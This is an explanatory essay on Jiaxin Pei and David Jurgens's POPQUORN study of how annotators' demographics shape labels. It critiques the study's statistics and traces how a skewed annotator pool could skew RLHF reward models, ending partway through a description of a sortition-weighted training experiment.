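# Jiaxin Pei on annotator demographics and whose values human feedback encodes

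## Pei's argument and how human labels enter a model

Jiaxin Pei researches natural language processing (NLP), the part of computer science that deals with human language. He and David Jurgens argue that people of different backgrounds judge the same text differently, so a model trained on the judgments of a narrow group learns that group's views. This matters outside NLP because companies train chatbots partly on paid workers' opinions of which answer is better.

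Pei took his doctorate at the University of Michigan under Jurgens, then became a postdoctoral fellow at Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI. He describes himself as the core developer of POTATO, free software for collecting labels on text, which Pei, Ananthasubramaniam and colleagues (2022) released in *POTATO*. He has since become an assistant professor at the University of Texas at Austin, whose School of Information welcomed him in August 2026 in *Chan Young Park, Jiaxin Pei Add to iSchool’s Human-Centered AI Expertise* (2026).

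Pei's argument about labels dates from his time as a doctoral student. He and Jurgens set it out in *When Do Annotator Demographics Matter?* (2023), alongside POPQUORN, a dataset of 45,000 labels from 1,484 people in the United States.

### Labels, and how researchers judge them

To train a model that flags offensive comments, a research team gathers thousands of comments and pays people, called annotators, to judge each one, say from 1 (not offensive at all) to 5 (very offensive). Their judgments are called labels, and the annotators whose labels go into one dataset form its annotator pool. Usually several annotators judge each comment, and the team merges their labels by averaging them or taking the majority. A training program then runs each comment through the model and compares the output with the merged label, which it treats as the correct measure of how offensive the comment is. It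 adjusts the model's internal numbers to shrink the gap. After enough rounds, the model can score comments that no annotator has seen.

In *Data Annotation as Measurement*, Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec (2026) count more than rating comments as annotation. They also include producing new data, such as video captions, and evaluating existing items, which includes picking the better of two AI answers. So people who compare chatbot answers are annotators in the same sense as people who rate Reddit comments, though the two groups answer quite different questions.

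A team can judge the quality of its labels by inter-annotator agreement. It gives the same item to several people and measures how closely their labels match. Teams generally can't check labels against the right answers because, as Harvey and colleagues point out, a team that already had the right answer for every item would not need annotators. Measuring agreement takes little arithmetic and no answer key, which largely explains why it became the usual test. A common measure is Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 when annotators agree fully and 0 when they agree no more than they would by chance. According to *Can We Hide Machines in the Crowd?* (2025), a fundamental assumption of annotation is that data are reliable when annotators agree well enough for the purpose at hand. Researchers who want a higher score run pilot studies or train their annotators until the labels converge.

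Agreement between annotators is a good test of quality for some tasks. If four annotators mark a word as a noun and a fifth marks it as a verb, the fifth has probably made a mistake, because grammar determines the answer. But judging whether a joke about someone's accent is offensive is a subjective task, meaning one with no single correct answer. A team that treats low agreement here as low quality assumes that a correct answer exists and that the dissenters missed it. Pei and Jurgens object to this assumption. They accept agreement as a test for tasks like marking parts of speech, but reject it as the single test for subjective tasks, where they think relying on it alone can do social harm.

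High agreement among annotators is weak evidence about whose views a dataset holds. Harvey and colleagues note that annotators can agree with one another while all misreading the concept in the same way. This suggests that five annotators who share an upbringing might agree more than five who do not, which would give a team seeking a high alpha a reason to keep its pool narrow. Harvey and colleagues do not test this inference.

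Low agreement is also hard to interpret. Harvey and colleagues separate five sources of disagreement: error, ambiguity, items that are impossible to label, subjectivity, and the identity of the annotators. Pei's argument is about the last two. A single alpha value combines all five, though they need different fixes. Clearer instructions may resolve ambiguity, for example, but they won't make two people with different norms of politeness judge the same email the same way.

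### Reinforcement learning from human feedback

Training a chatbot adds a further stage. A language model trained only to predict the next word of web text is good at continuing text but unreliable at following instructions. Nobody can write down a formula for a good answer, so developers use people's choices between answers as a stand-in. Preference data record which of two or more model answers an annotator preferred. Because developers rely on these choices, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) calls preference data the "engine" of the method it is named after, RLHF for short. The method has three steps. The example here is the version that Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) used at OpenAI in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, because Pei and Jurgens cite it.

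1. Annotators compare answers. The language model produces several answers to the same prompt and an annotator ranks them. Ouyang and colleagues showed their annotators between four and nine at a time.
2. Developers train a reward model on the rankings. This second model takes a prompt and an answer and returns a score. Training adjusts it until the answers that annotators preferred tend to score higher than the ones they passed over.
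3. Developers train the language model against the reward model. The language model answers fresh prompts, the reward model scores the answers, and training makes high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. A penalty keeps the language model from drifting too far from where it began.

In the third step, the reward model scores the answers and annotators label nothing. Ouyang and colleagues used about 31,000 prompts in this step. Their annotators were about 40 contractors, who had also written sample answers for an earlier round of training. A small group's judgments can therefore shape a model's behaviour on many questions the group never saw.

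Ouyang and colleagues acknowledged in 2022 that their procedure aligns a model to "the stated preferences of a specific group of people", mostly their annotators and themselves, and that an annotator's identity, beliefs and cultural background may affect the value judgments involved. The worry about whose preferences a chatbot learns is thus older than POPQUORN. Pei and Jurgens contributed measurements, collecting labels from a large pool of annotators on several kinds of task and recording each annotator's background. They say earlier studies had mostly looked at one or two traits, such as gender, and at one kind of task, such as spotting toxic language.

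### The argument in five steps

Pei and Jurgens do not number their claims. Put in order, the argument has four premises and a recommendation.

1. On subjective tasks, an annotator's background shifts the labels. In their words, "Annotators are not fungible."
2. These differences are legitimate. On more subjective tasks they are "not mistakes but rather valid differences in views".
3. Existing annotator pools are skewed. An existing dataset "might be annotated by a demographically-biased group of annotators".
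4. Models learn the views of the pool. The voices in a dataset end up "captured in models trained on the data".
5. So dataset makers should find out who their annotators are and recruit more evenly: "collecting labels from a demographically balanced pool of crowd workers is important".

The first premise is empirical, and Pei and Jurgens built POPQUORN to test it. They also give a general reason to expect it to hold. They argue that social science exists partly because people differ in systematic ways, and that labelling text is a human activity like any other, so it would be odd if annotators didn't differ systematically too.

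The second premise is short but important, because without it the first would only call for better training of annotators. Regularity is part of the case for treating a difference of opinion as valid. Careless clicking should not line up with race or education, so when politeness ratings do, Pei and Jurgens see culturally situated judgment where others would see noise. But regularity cannot be enough, because accuracy on POPQUORN's reading task, in which annotators find the answer to a question in a passage, also varied with background. Pei and Jurgens treat that variation as a difference in performance and link it to unequal schooling and opportunity. The pattern in the data is similar in both cases, and the different treatment rests on a prior decision that the reading task has correct answers and the politeness task does not.

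That decision sometimes belongs to whoever commissions the labels. *Data Annotations as Pedagogical Hints* (2026) distinguishes a prescriptive view of annotation, which assumes one correct label, from a descriptive view, which allows several valid readings. A company that wants its written rules on abuse applied consistently can reasonably take the prescriptive view even of offensive language, in which case an annotator who ignores the rules has made a mistake. Pei and Jurgens asked people how offensive or polite a text seemed to them. That is a descriptive question, for which the second premise is persuasive. Even researchers who defend disagreement need some way to catch annotators who aren't reading the texts. In a pilot for the offensiveness task, Pei and Jurgens dropped one of eight annotators for a very low competence score, calculated with a tool that infers competence largely from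 patterns of agreement among annotators' labels.

Fleisig, Blodgett and colleagues (2024), in *The Perspectivist Paradigm Shift*, describe a wider movement called perspectivism. Its supporters treat disagreement between annotators as information, and think differing labels on subjective tasks should be kept and modelled rather than merged into one.

Pei and Jurgens are right to word the third premise cautiously, because their evidence is indirect. On an older set of Reddit comments, the original scores matched the ratings of their White annotators more closely than those of their Black or Asian annotators. This suggests who the original annotators were but doesn't establish it. Pei and Jurgens also cite a review of 63 offensive-language datasets, only 12 of which reported detailed information about the annotators. The skew is therefore hard to prove or rule out for most datasets, which by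 itself is a decent argument for the first half of the recommendation, recording who the annotators were. Doing so takes little effort and makes sense even if a given pool turns out to be fine.

The fourth premise is almost trivially true for a simple classifier, since it is trained to reproduce the labels. Pei and Jurgens did not train a classifier on POPQUORN to measure the size of the effect. The premise is less obvious for a chatbot, because its behaviour also depends on the web text it first learned from and on the instructions its developers wrote for the annotators. Ouyang and colleagues list both among the factors that determine whom a model is aligned to.

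Pei's recommendation rests on a moral assumption in addition to the four premises, that a model ought to reflect more people than those who happened to label its data. Few would dispute this for a tool the whole public uses, but it is much less clear what a "balanced" pool is. It could be a representative pool, which matches each group's share of a stated population, or an equal-share pool, which takes the same share of labels from each group regardless of its size. Pei and Jurgens appear to mean a representative pool, since they built POPQUORN from samples that match the US population by sex, age and race, and they describe the census categories behind those samples as a way to estimate a "balanced sample". In such a pool, a group that makes up a tenth of the population supplies on average one label in ten. If the team then keeps only the majority label, that group's distinctive view is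 almost as sure to disappear as if the team had recruited none of its members.

### What Pei has said himself, and Prolific's part

Pei described two different goals in a 2023 press release from the University of Michigan School of Information, *Building reliable AI models requires understanding the people behind the datasets*. He said that when only one part of the population labels the data, the resulting system "may not represent the average viewpoint". This implies that the system should represent the average, which a representative pool of annotators would achieve. Later in the release, he said that POPQUORN helps ensure that everyone has "equitable systems that match their beliefs and backgrounds". That goal is much harder to meet, because if two groups differ about what is offensive, one model that gives an average answer cannot match both.

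Jurgens, speaking about ChatGPT, asked the best-known question in the release: "whose values are we instilling in the trained model?" He then warned that taking a representative sample "without accounting for differences" would continue to marginalize some groups. His warning goes further than the recommendation in the paper he wrote with Pei. It also fits the second premise better, because if the differences are valid views, averaging them away loses something even when the pool is representative. The two speakers in Prolific's webinar on the subject, *How can we improve AI alignment?*, are Jurgens and Hua Shen, not Pei.

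Pei's own argument about chatbots in 2023 was less developed than the publicity implied. Pei and Jurgens mention RLHF in their introduction, as a reason good labels still matter, and the alignment of language models with human values in one sentence of their discussion. Their four tasks are rating offensive comments, answering questions about a passage, rewriting emails to sound more polite, and rating how polite emails are. Annotators do not compare two model answers in any of them, so applying the findings to preference data is an argument by analogy. The analogy is reasonable, since choosing the better answer often requires the same kind of social judgment, but POPQUORN does not test it.

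Prolific, which recruited the annotators, has a commercial stake in the conclusion because it sells access to online study participants, including samples matched to a national population. Pei and Jurgens thank it for "generous support" without saying what that support was, and the first three letters of the dataset's name, POPQUORN, come from "Potato-Prolific". Prolific's *New research warns of AI bias dangers* (2023) calls the study a collaboration and offers AI developers "nationally representative or custom demographic groups for their RLHF needs". In it, Prolific's chief executive, Phelim Bradley, says that anyone building AI systems must use nationally representative people, which is a stronger claim than anything Pei and Jurgens wrote. A second company post, *Potato and Prolific* (Denison, 2023), says that the partners chose the four tasks together and ends by directing readers to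 the sales team.

This is no reason to dismiss the measurements, since Pei and Jurgens published the labels and the annotators' backgrounds, so anyone can rerun the analysis. The stake is more relevant to the claim that a balanced pool is the remedy and to the claim that Prolific's participants produce high-quality labels with little filtering, which Pei and Jurgens list among their contributions. They collected new ratings for 1,500 Reddit comments, not the 6,000 reported in both the university's release and Prolific's announcement. The larger figure is the size of the older dataset from which those comments came.

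## Do people of different backgrounds label differently? The POPQUORN evidence

Pei and Jurgens chose four tasks that differ in subjectivity and difficulty, and recruited a separate nationally representative sample of Americans for each. Annotators reported their backgrounds in a questionnaire at the end.

| Task | Texts | Annotators | Labels | Labels per annotator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rate how offensive a Reddit comment is (1 to 5) | 1,500 | 262 | 13,036 | about 50 |
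| Highlight the answer to a question in a passage | 1,000 | 459 | 4,576 | about 10 |
| Rewrite a work email to sound more polite | 1,429 | 257 | 2,346 | about 9 |
| Rate how polite an email is (1 to 5) | 3,718 | 506 | 25,042 | about 50 |

Pei and Jurgens chose many moderately offensive comments from Ruddit, an older set of Reddit comments, because they suspected that background matters most in borderline cases. If they were right, the gaps between groups in POPQUORN are probably larger than a team would find on an ordinary mix of comments.

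### Gaps between groups

To compare groups, Pei and Jurgens used regression, a statistical method, to predict each rating from the annotator's gender, age, race and education. Their model also includes a random effect, a separate adjustment for each comment or email, so that annotators who happened to receive nastier comments do not look stricter than the rest. Each coefficient is the gap, in points on the 1 to 5 scale, between one group and a reference group when the other traits are equal. The reference groups are Asian annotators, men, people aged 18 to 25 and people whose education ended with high school.

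Compared with Asian annotators, Black annotators rated the same comments 0.184 points more offensive, while White annotators rated them 0.104 points less offensive and Hispanic annotators 0.405 points less. People aged 60 to 64 gave offensiveness ratings 0.309 points higher than the youngest group did. Men and women rated alike, and education made no significant difference.

Annotators with a college degree rated emails 0.145 points less polite than those with a high school diploma did. Black annotators rated emails 0.192 points more polite than Asian annotators did, and every older age group gave higher politeness ratings than the youngest.

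These gaps are modest. The 0.29-point gap between Black and White annotators on offensiveness is what would result if two in every seven Black annotators rated a comment one point higher than a White annotator would and the other five rated it the same. Individuals differ far more: Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of agreement between annotators, was only 0.29 for offensiveness and 0.43 for politeness.

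Black annotators and annotators in their early sixties gave higher ratings for both offensiveness and politeness, even though a high rating is unfavorable on the first scale and favorable on the second. Some of the gap could therefore come from how people use a five-point scale rather than from what they find offensive or polite. Pei and Jurgens's cultural explanation may be right, but the ratings alone aren't enough to distinguish it from a difference in scale use. Only the cultural explanation supports the premise that the differences are valid views.

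### The reading task and the rewriting task

That premise does not apply to the reading task, which has right answers. Pei and Jurgens scored each answer by F1, which measures, from 0 to 1, how much the highlighted words overlap with the official answer. White annotators scored 0.062 lower than Asian annotators, Black annotators 0.092 lower and Hispanic annotators 0.149 lower. People with a graduate degree scored 0.060 higher than those with a high school diploma.

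A low F1 score does not always mean the annotator made a mistake, though. If the official answer is "1945" and an annotator highlights "in spring 1945", the score falls to 0.5. In a sample of errors, Pei and Jurgens found that annotators had mostly located the answer but highlighted too much text. In 8 of the 50 imperfect answers they checked by hand, the annotators were right and the official answer was wrong. Some of the gap between groups may therefore reflect how people understood the instruction to highlight.

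The reading result also gives little support to Pei's recommendation. A team that wants correct answers needs good readers, or several readers per question, and has no obvious reason to balance them by race. Balance matters on the rating tasks because they have no answer key.

Pei and Jurgens write that background is significantly associated with ratings and performance "on all four tasks", but they report regressions only for offensiveness, reading and politeness. For the fourth task, rewriting, they show that annotators made real changes, which raised the average politeness rating from 2.8 to 3.6, but neither the main text nor the appendix compares rewrites across groups.

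### Fifty ratings from one person

The significance tests have a more serious problem because the regression adjusts for each comment but not for each annotator. Each annotator in the two rating tasks judged about 50 texts, and some people rate everything high. If a 62-year-old does this, the regression treats their 50 high ratings almost as if 50 people aged 60 to 64 had given them. This has little effect on the estimated gaps, but it makes them look much more certain than they are.

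Statisticians approximate the damage with the design effect:

1 + (m − 1) × ICC

Here m is the number of ratings per annotator. ICC, the intraclass correlation, is the share of the remaining variation in ratings that comes from stable differences between annotators. The standard error, which measures an estimate's uncertainty, should grow by a factor of the square root of the design effect. With 50 ratings per annotator and an assumed ICC of 0.1, the design effect is 5.9, so the standard error should be 2.4 times as large.

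Maurer, Linde and Lapesa (2026), in *Who and What?*, applied the correction to the actual offensiveness ratings. They ran the regression once as Pei and Jurgens had, then again with a random effect for each annotator. The gap between Black and Asian annotators barely changed, from 0.183 to 0.187, but its standard error rose from 0.045 to 0.160, and no demographic effect remained statistically significant. This roughly 3.6-fold increase in the standard error implies an ICC near 0.24, so the assumed 0.1 was too low.

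The table shows z-scores, which are gaps divided by their standard errors. By convention, a gap counts as significant when its z-score is above about 2 or below about -2. Maurer and colleagues did not redo the politeness ratings, so the last two columns are rough illustrations, calculated from the formula, of what would happen if they did, not published results.

| Comparison | z-score as published | With ICC of 0.1 | With ICC of 0.24 |
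|---|---|---|---|
| Offensiveness: Black vs Asian | 4.1 | 1.7 | 1.2 |
| Offensiveness: Hispanic vs Asian | −5.2 | −2.1 | −1.4 |
| Offensiveness: ages 60–64 vs 18–25 | 6.2 | 2.5 | 1.7 |
| Politeness: Black vs Asian | 6.1 | 2.5 | 1.7 |
| Politeness: college vs high school | −9.4 | −3.9 | −2.6 |
| Politeness: ages 50–54 vs 18–25 | 10.3 | 4.2 | 2.9 |

If annotators vary as much on politeness as on offensiveness, the education gap and some of the age gaps probably remain, but the gap between Black and Asian annotators does not. The problem affects the reading task less because each person answered only ten questions.

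Groups may still differ even when a difference loses significance. After the correction, the offensiveness ratings are compatible with Black annotators rating anywhere from slightly lower than Asian annotators to half a point higher, and there are too few people to narrow that range. *Which Demographics do LLMs Default to During Annotation?* (Schäfer, Combs and colleagues, 2024) counts ratings by race in a sample of the POPQUORN data. That count suggests that the offensiveness task had nearly 200 White, just over 30 Black, about 20 Asian and perhaps five or six Hispanic annotators. The largest racial coefficient in the offensiveness regression, −0.405 for Hispanic annotators, is therefore based on about half a dozen people.

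Both regressions use the 20 or so Asian annotators as the reference group, which is so small that every racial comparison is imprecise. Pei's argument depends more on the gap between Black and White annotators, which neither regression tests directly. The corrected standard errors and approximate head counts imply a z-score of roughly 2.6 for that gap. This is a rough estimate for one of several possible comparisons, but it suggests that the gap remains after the correction.

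Schäfer and colleagues offer some support from the same data. They had two language models, GPT-4o and Claude, rate the POPQUORN texts and measured how far each human rating fell from the model's. With a random effect included for each annotator, the models' offensiveness ratings were 0.19 to 0.22 points further from Black annotators' ratings than from White annotators' ratings, a significant difference. Because the prompts did not describe any particular annotator, the difference must come from the human ratings. The comparison covers only distance from the models' ratings, so it does not show which group rated higher.

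In their main analysis, Maurer and colleagues tested 455 possible effects on the offensiveness ratings, including features of the comments and combinations of those features with annotators' traits. They used a method that shrinks weak effects towards zero. Seven effects remained, and none was a demographic trait by itself. In one, hateful words raised ratings more the older the annotators were. They call their approach conservative, so it could have missed small overall gaps between groups. Still, the result suggests that groups may differ more in their reactions to particular texts than in their general strictness.

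### Who labelled Ruddit?

Pei and Jurgens infer from correlations that Ruddit's original annotators were probably White. For each comment, they averaged the new ratings by racial group, then correlated the averages with the original scores. The correlation was 0.66 for White annotators and about 0.41 for Black and Asian annotators.

The comparison is uneven because far more annotators were White than Black. Each comment received 8.7 ratings on average. Going by Schäfer and colleagues' counts, about 6.6 of those came from White annotators and 1.1 from Black annotators. The average rating from Black annotators was therefore often one person's opinion, and some comments had no rating from a Black annotator. One person's rating is noisier than an average of six or seven, and noise lowers the correlation between two groups' ratings even when the groups see the comments the same way.

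The Spearman-Brown formula estimates how much. If one rating has reliability a, the average of k ratings has reliability:

k × a / (1 + (k − 1) × a)

If alpha (0.29) is the reliability of one rating, the average of one and a half ratings has a reliability of 0.38, and the average of 6.6 ratings has a reliability of 0.73. A correlation with an outside score shrinks with the square root of reliability, so the correlation of 0.66 for White annotators would fall to between 0.42 and 0.48 if each comment had only one to one and a half White ratings. The reported correlation for Black annotators is about 0.41, so the number of ratings could explain most of the gap between the two groups, and perhaps nearly all of it.

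This calculation is an unpublished estimate that assumes White annotators agree among themselves about as much as the whole pool does. The formula predicts a correlation of 0.68 for the average of all 8.7 ratings, close to the 0.67 that Pei and Jurgens report. A proper test could use the public data to draw one White rating per comment at random and correlate those ratings with the Ruddit scores. If the result is close to 0.41, the comparison provides almost no evidence about the race of the original annotators.

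The Ruddit comparison and the regression also measure different things. A correlation ignores any fixed difference in level. If Black annotators had rated every comment exactly 0.29 points higher than White annotators, both groups would correlate equally well with Ruddit. Ruddit's original annotators didn't use a rating scale, but picked the most and least offensive comments from small sets, a method called best-worst scaling. Someone who finds everything a little more offensive still picks the same comment as the worst. Only disagreement about which comments are worse can affect these scores, and the same is true of preference data, where annotators compare answers.

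Ruddit's annotators may well have been mostly White, but the comparison is weak evidence of it.

### Evidence from other annotators

Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2021) had already found a similar gap between Black and White annotators in *Annotators with Attitudes*. They asked 641 Americans to rate 15 posts. Black annotators rated the offensiveness of posts with anti-Black content at 3.85 out of 5 on average, and White annotators at 3.59. This 0.26 gap is close to the 0.29 in POPQUORN, though Sap and colleagues chose posts on which a racial difference was especially likely. They compared one average per annotator, so repeated ratings by the same person do not inflate the result.

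Beliefs mattered much more than race. On the same posts, annotators' scores on a scale of racist beliefs correlated at −0.51 with their offensiveness ratings. The differences by race and gender, converted to correlations, are no larger than about 0.16. In a second study, in which 173 annotators rated 571 posts, Sap and colleagues included a random effect for each annotator, which Pei and Jurgens left out. For anti-Black posts, Sap and colleagues report significant or nearly significant associations only with beliefs.

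This complicates a recommendation to balance annotators by demographics, because a pool can match the census on sex, age and race and still be lopsided in what its members think about racism or free speech. Pei and Jurgens did not include beliefs in their regressions, so we can't tell from POPQUORN how much of a racial gap would remain among people with similar attitudes. Sap and colleagues do give good support to the broader idea that disagreement isn't just carelessness. Conservative annotators in their study tended to rate anti-Black posts as less toxic but posts in African American English as more toxic, which general leniency can't explain.

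The evidence on gender is mixed. Sap and colleagues found that women rated anti-Black posts as more offensive than men did, while Pei and Jurgens found no difference in how men and women rated Reddit comments. *Beyond Demographics* (Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2022 study by Biester and colleagues as finding no relevant association with annotator gender. Gender may matter for only some content, in which case one overall figure would be misleading.

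*DICES Dataset* (2023) presents safety ratings of chatbot conversations, along with the race, age and gender of the annotators. Each conversation has many ratings so that groups can be compared. In the part that Orlikowski and colleagues use, 104 annotators each rated practically all of 350 conversations. Every group therefore rated the same conversations, which avoids the Ruddit comparison's problem of averages based on few ratings. But splitting 104 annotators by race still leaves small groups.

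A more recent study used a task closer to the choices in preference data and found little difference between groups. In *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs*, Taubenfeld, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) showed 550 annotators short dilemmas in which someone asks for advice, such as whether to confront a colleague or let the matter go. Ten annotators picked the better of two actions for each dilemma. Women chose the more empathetic action 41% of the time and men 43%. Annotators in the United States and England both chose it 42% of the time. The widest gap on empathy was by age, with 47% for people under 35 and 41% or 42% for the older groups.

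These figures are averages over hundreds of dilemmas, so the groups could still disagree about particular ones. Two groups might each choose the empathetic action 42% of the time but in different situations, and a model trained on one group's choices would then learn to give different advice from a model trained on the other's. The participants were also mostly American and British, and Taubenfeld and colleagues did not break the results down by race, the trait on which Pei and Jurgens base their argument about Ruddit.

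## From a skewed annotator pool to a skewed reward model

Pei's fourth premise, that a model learns the views of its annotator pool, needs a separate check for chatbots because POPQUORN contains no preference data. Part of that check can be done with arithmetic, since the usual way of training a reward model determines what happens when annotators disagree.

### One reward for two groups

Most reward models use a formula that the statisticians Bradley and Terry published in 1952. Each answer gets a score, its reward r, and the gap between two rewards gives the probability that an annotator prefers one answer to the other:

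P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B)))

Equal rewards give a probability of 0.5, and a gap of 1 gives 0.73. The formula doesn't depend on who is judging. Developers pool everyone's comparisons and fit one set of rewards to them.

Suppose a share p of the pooled comparisons favours A, and call the reward gap d. Training looks for the d that makes the recorded choices most likely, which means maximising:

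p × log(P) + (1 − p) × log(1 − P)

The slope of this expression with respect to d is p − P, so it peaks where P equals p. Solving for the gap gives:

d = log(p / (1 − p))

This is the log-odds of the pooled preference. A real reward model scores millions of answers with one network and only approximates this value, but its target is still the pool's overall vote, regardless of the mix of groups that produced it.

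In a hypothetical population of two groups, members of group 1 prefer A with probability 0.7 and members of group 2 with probability 0.2. Group 1 makes up 65% of the population but 85% of a skewed annotator pool.

| Pool | Group 1 / group 2 | Pooled preference for A | Reward gap | Favoured answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skewed | 85 / 15 | 0.625 | +0.51 | A |
| Representative | 65 / 35 | 0.525 | +0.10 | A |
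| Equal-share | 50 / 50 | 0.450 | −0.20 | B |

Correcting the skew shrinks the gap by four-fifths but does not change the winner, because A wins whenever group 1 supplies more than 60% of the comparisons. A team that follows the advice to recruit a "balanced" pool could train its model towards either answer, depending on whether it takes "balanced" to mean representative or equal shares. Neither pool is neutral, since the representative one overrides group 2's stronger preference and the equal-share one gives each member of group 2 nearly twice the influence of a member of group 1. The middle row illustrates Jurgens's warning that representative samples can go on marginalizing some groups.

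The next stage of training can turn a narrow majority into near unanimity. In theory, a language model trained optimally against a reward model multiplies its original odds of giving A rather than B by exp(d / β), where β is the strength of the penalty for drifting from the starting model. Ouyang and colleagues set β to 0.02. If A and B were equally likely at the start, a gap d of 0.10 would make A about 150 times as likely as B, even though A won only 52.5% of the vote. Actual training stops well short of this optimum, so the figure shows only the direction of the effect.

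### Who the annotators are

Companies have disclosed little about their annotators, and most of that is old. The annotators for OpenAI's *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) were more likely to be White and American. The company's pool looked quite different two years later. Of the roughly 40 contractors who worked for Ouyang and colleagues, 19 answered an anonymous survey. Just over half gave their ethnicity as Southeast Asian and about a third as White. By nationality, 22% were Filipino, 22% Bangladeshi and 17% American. Three-quarters were under 35, and nearly nine in ten had a degree.

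Anthropic's early annotators lived in the United States. According to Chalkidis's survey of company documents, *Decoding Alignment* (2025), the pool for *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) was 68% White. About 80% were 45 or younger, and more than 70% had a degree. A companion project, *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (2022), compares census figures with those for 324 workers hired to provoke harmful answers. The workers were 79% White, compared with 75.8% of the country, and 66% had a degree, compared with 32.9%. Google's *LaMDA* (2022) reports that annotators aged 25 to 34 were overrepresented.

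These pools were skewed far more by age and education than by race. This affects how Pei's findings apply to them because, in POPQUORN, education was associated with politeness ratings but not with offensiveness ratings.

Counting annotators can also be misleading, because some contribute far more data than others. In *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms*, about 50 of the roughly 300 workers produced about 80% of the attacks. A company could match its annotators to the census and still get most of its data from a few of them.

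Selecting annotators for their opinions may shape a pool more than selecting them for their backgrounds. Ouyang and colleagues tested candidates on how often they agreed with the researchers' own labels, with a soft cutoff of 75%, both for flagging sensitive text and for ranking answers. Contractors from ten countries who all pass such a test will tend to share the researchers' judgment, however varied their demographics. Ouyang and colleagues add that for legal reasons they could not hire contractors by demographic criteria, so they asked candidates which cultural groups they felt able to spot sensitive speech about. This is a practical obstacle to Pei's recommendation, because a company that engages its own annotators may not be free to set quotas the way a researcher does when ordering a sample from Prolific.

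Outsiders can't check whether the annotator pools for current chatbots are skewed. Chalkidis reviewed the published documents for six model families from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Alibaba, up to GPT-5 in August 2025, and found annotator demographics only for the early OpenAI and Anthropic work. Meta reported about 1.4 million comparisons for Llama 2 but didn't give the number of annotators or their backgrounds.

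Academic researchers have partly filled the gap. In 2024, Kirk and colleagues released PRISM, a public dataset in which people from many countries converse with language models and score competing answers. It links each score to a profile of the annotator, including age, gender, education, ethnicity and religion. Three of the studies below use PRISM, which is much closer than POPQUORN to the data that companies use for RLHF.

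### Whose judgments trained models resemble

*Sociodemographic Prompting is Not Yet an Effective Approach for Simulating Subjective Judgments* (Sun, Choi and colleagues, 2023), which Pei and Jurgens co-authored, compares finished models with groups of POPQUORN annotators to look for skew. In the 2025 version, nine language models rated the offensiveness and politeness of the texts. For each text, the team measured how far each model's rating was from each annotator group's average. On both tasks, all nine models were closer to White annotators' averages than to those of Black or Asian annotators.

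The uneven number of ratings behind each average, which weakened the Ruddit comparison, also inflates this result. Given how little POPQUORN's annotators agree on offensiveness, a model that perfectly predicted the average American's rating would still differ by roughly 0.3 points from the average rating of six or seven White annotators, and by roughly 0.8 from a single Black annotator's rating. These estimates are unpublished and assume that the groups do not differ at all. The direction of the finding may still be right for offensiveness, since Schäfer and colleagues' comparison with individual ratings avoids this problem and gives a result in the same direction.

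Even a solid result would not show that annotators caused the pattern, because models also pick up attitudes from the web text they first learn from, and Sun and colleagues compared only finished models. Two of the nine, FLAN-T5-XXL and FLAN-UL2, showed the same pattern even though Google trained them on worked examples of tasks and not on preference data, so preference data cannot be the whole explanation.

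The team also tried sociodemographic prompting, which means asking a model to judge as a person with given traits would. For example, they asked how offensive a Black person would find a comment. This brought GPT-3.5 closer to Black annotators' offensiveness ratings but didn't help GPT-4, and it moved both models further from Black annotators' politeness ratings. Developers therefore can't count on fixing a skew after training by naming the missing group in a prompt.

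*Reward Model Perspectives* (Yang, 2025) tested seven publicly available reward models directly by having them score every possible answer to 493 opinion-survey questions. Yang converted the scores into percentages and compared them with the real answers of 60 groups of Americans, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. In a similar test on PRISM, the match with the respondents as a whole ranged from 0.732 to 0.930, depending on the reward model. The choice of reward model affected the match more than the choice of demographic group did. Some of the variation between reward models may reflect how widely they space their scores, because wider spacing makes a model look more opinionated after the conversion.

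Yang puts more weight on the order of the groups, which was fairly stable across reward models. The average rank correlation was 0.67, where 1 would mean an identical order. It was 0.91 among income groups and 0.80 among age groups but only 0.30 among ethnic groups, so the models did not clearly agree on which ethnic group they matched best. The closest match was with people from the American South with less formal education. The disclosed annotator pools were highly educated, so this result is odd if reward models simply copy their annotators. But Yang compared the reward models with survey respondents, not with the annotators behind each one, so the result can't show whether they do. Yang stresses the order because training depends on relative rewards, but this reasoning is also loose, because training depends on how a reward model ranks answers, not groups.

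### Experiments that change the annotators

A proper test of the fourth premise would change only whose feedback is used and keep the model and training method constant. Two recent studies come close to this.

For *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs in Safety* (2026), Ali, Zhao and colleagues recruited 1,095 people in the United States and Germany through Prolific. Each person rated five chatbot answers to prompts about gender on toxicity, emotional awareness and three other qualities. The team trained seven language models on equal amounts of feedback from contrasting groups and had GPT-4o-mini score the models' answers. Models trained on women's ratings produced answers about 3.5 percentage points less toxic than models trained on men's. Models trained on White annotators' ratings had emotional awareness scores about 5 points higher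 than models trained on Black annotators', and the gap was about the same between models trained on liberals' ratings and those trained on conservatives', with the liberal-trained models scoring higher.

This is the most direct support for the premise so far, because changing the group of annotators modestly changes the model's behaviour. The pattern held across all seven models, but they learned from the same few hundred people, so it could still be due to chance in who was recruited. Repeating the experiment with annotators split at random would show how large a gap chance alone produces.

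It is less clear that the models learned each group's values. Black annotators rated the same answers as more emotionally aware than White annotators did, perhaps because they applied a lower standard or noticed something White annotators missed. GPT-4o-mini's scores then determined which trained model counted as more emotionally aware, and those scores could be closer to one group's standard. Ali and colleagues report 85% agreement between the scores and human experts, but that figure doesn't show whose standard the experts applied.

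In another of their comparisons, training on every individual rating cut toxicity by 24 points, while training on the majority rating cut it by 16. That 8-point difference is more than twice the difference between training on women's ratings and training on men's.

Sana, Wu and Wells (2026), in *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF*, tested something closer to Pei's recommendation. Sortition means choosing people by lottery within demographic quotas, as organisers of citizens' assemblies do. From the 1,394 PRISM annotators with usable comparisons, the team drew a panel of 145 that matched US adults on seven traits, including ethnicity, religion, education and age. They trained Llama models in four ways:

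- on all 57,750 comparisons, unweighted;
- on all the comparisons, with each annotator weighted by their chance of selection for the panel;
- on the 5,737 comparisons from the panel alone;
- on 9,541 comparisons from 230 people whom PRISM itself marks as a representative US sample.

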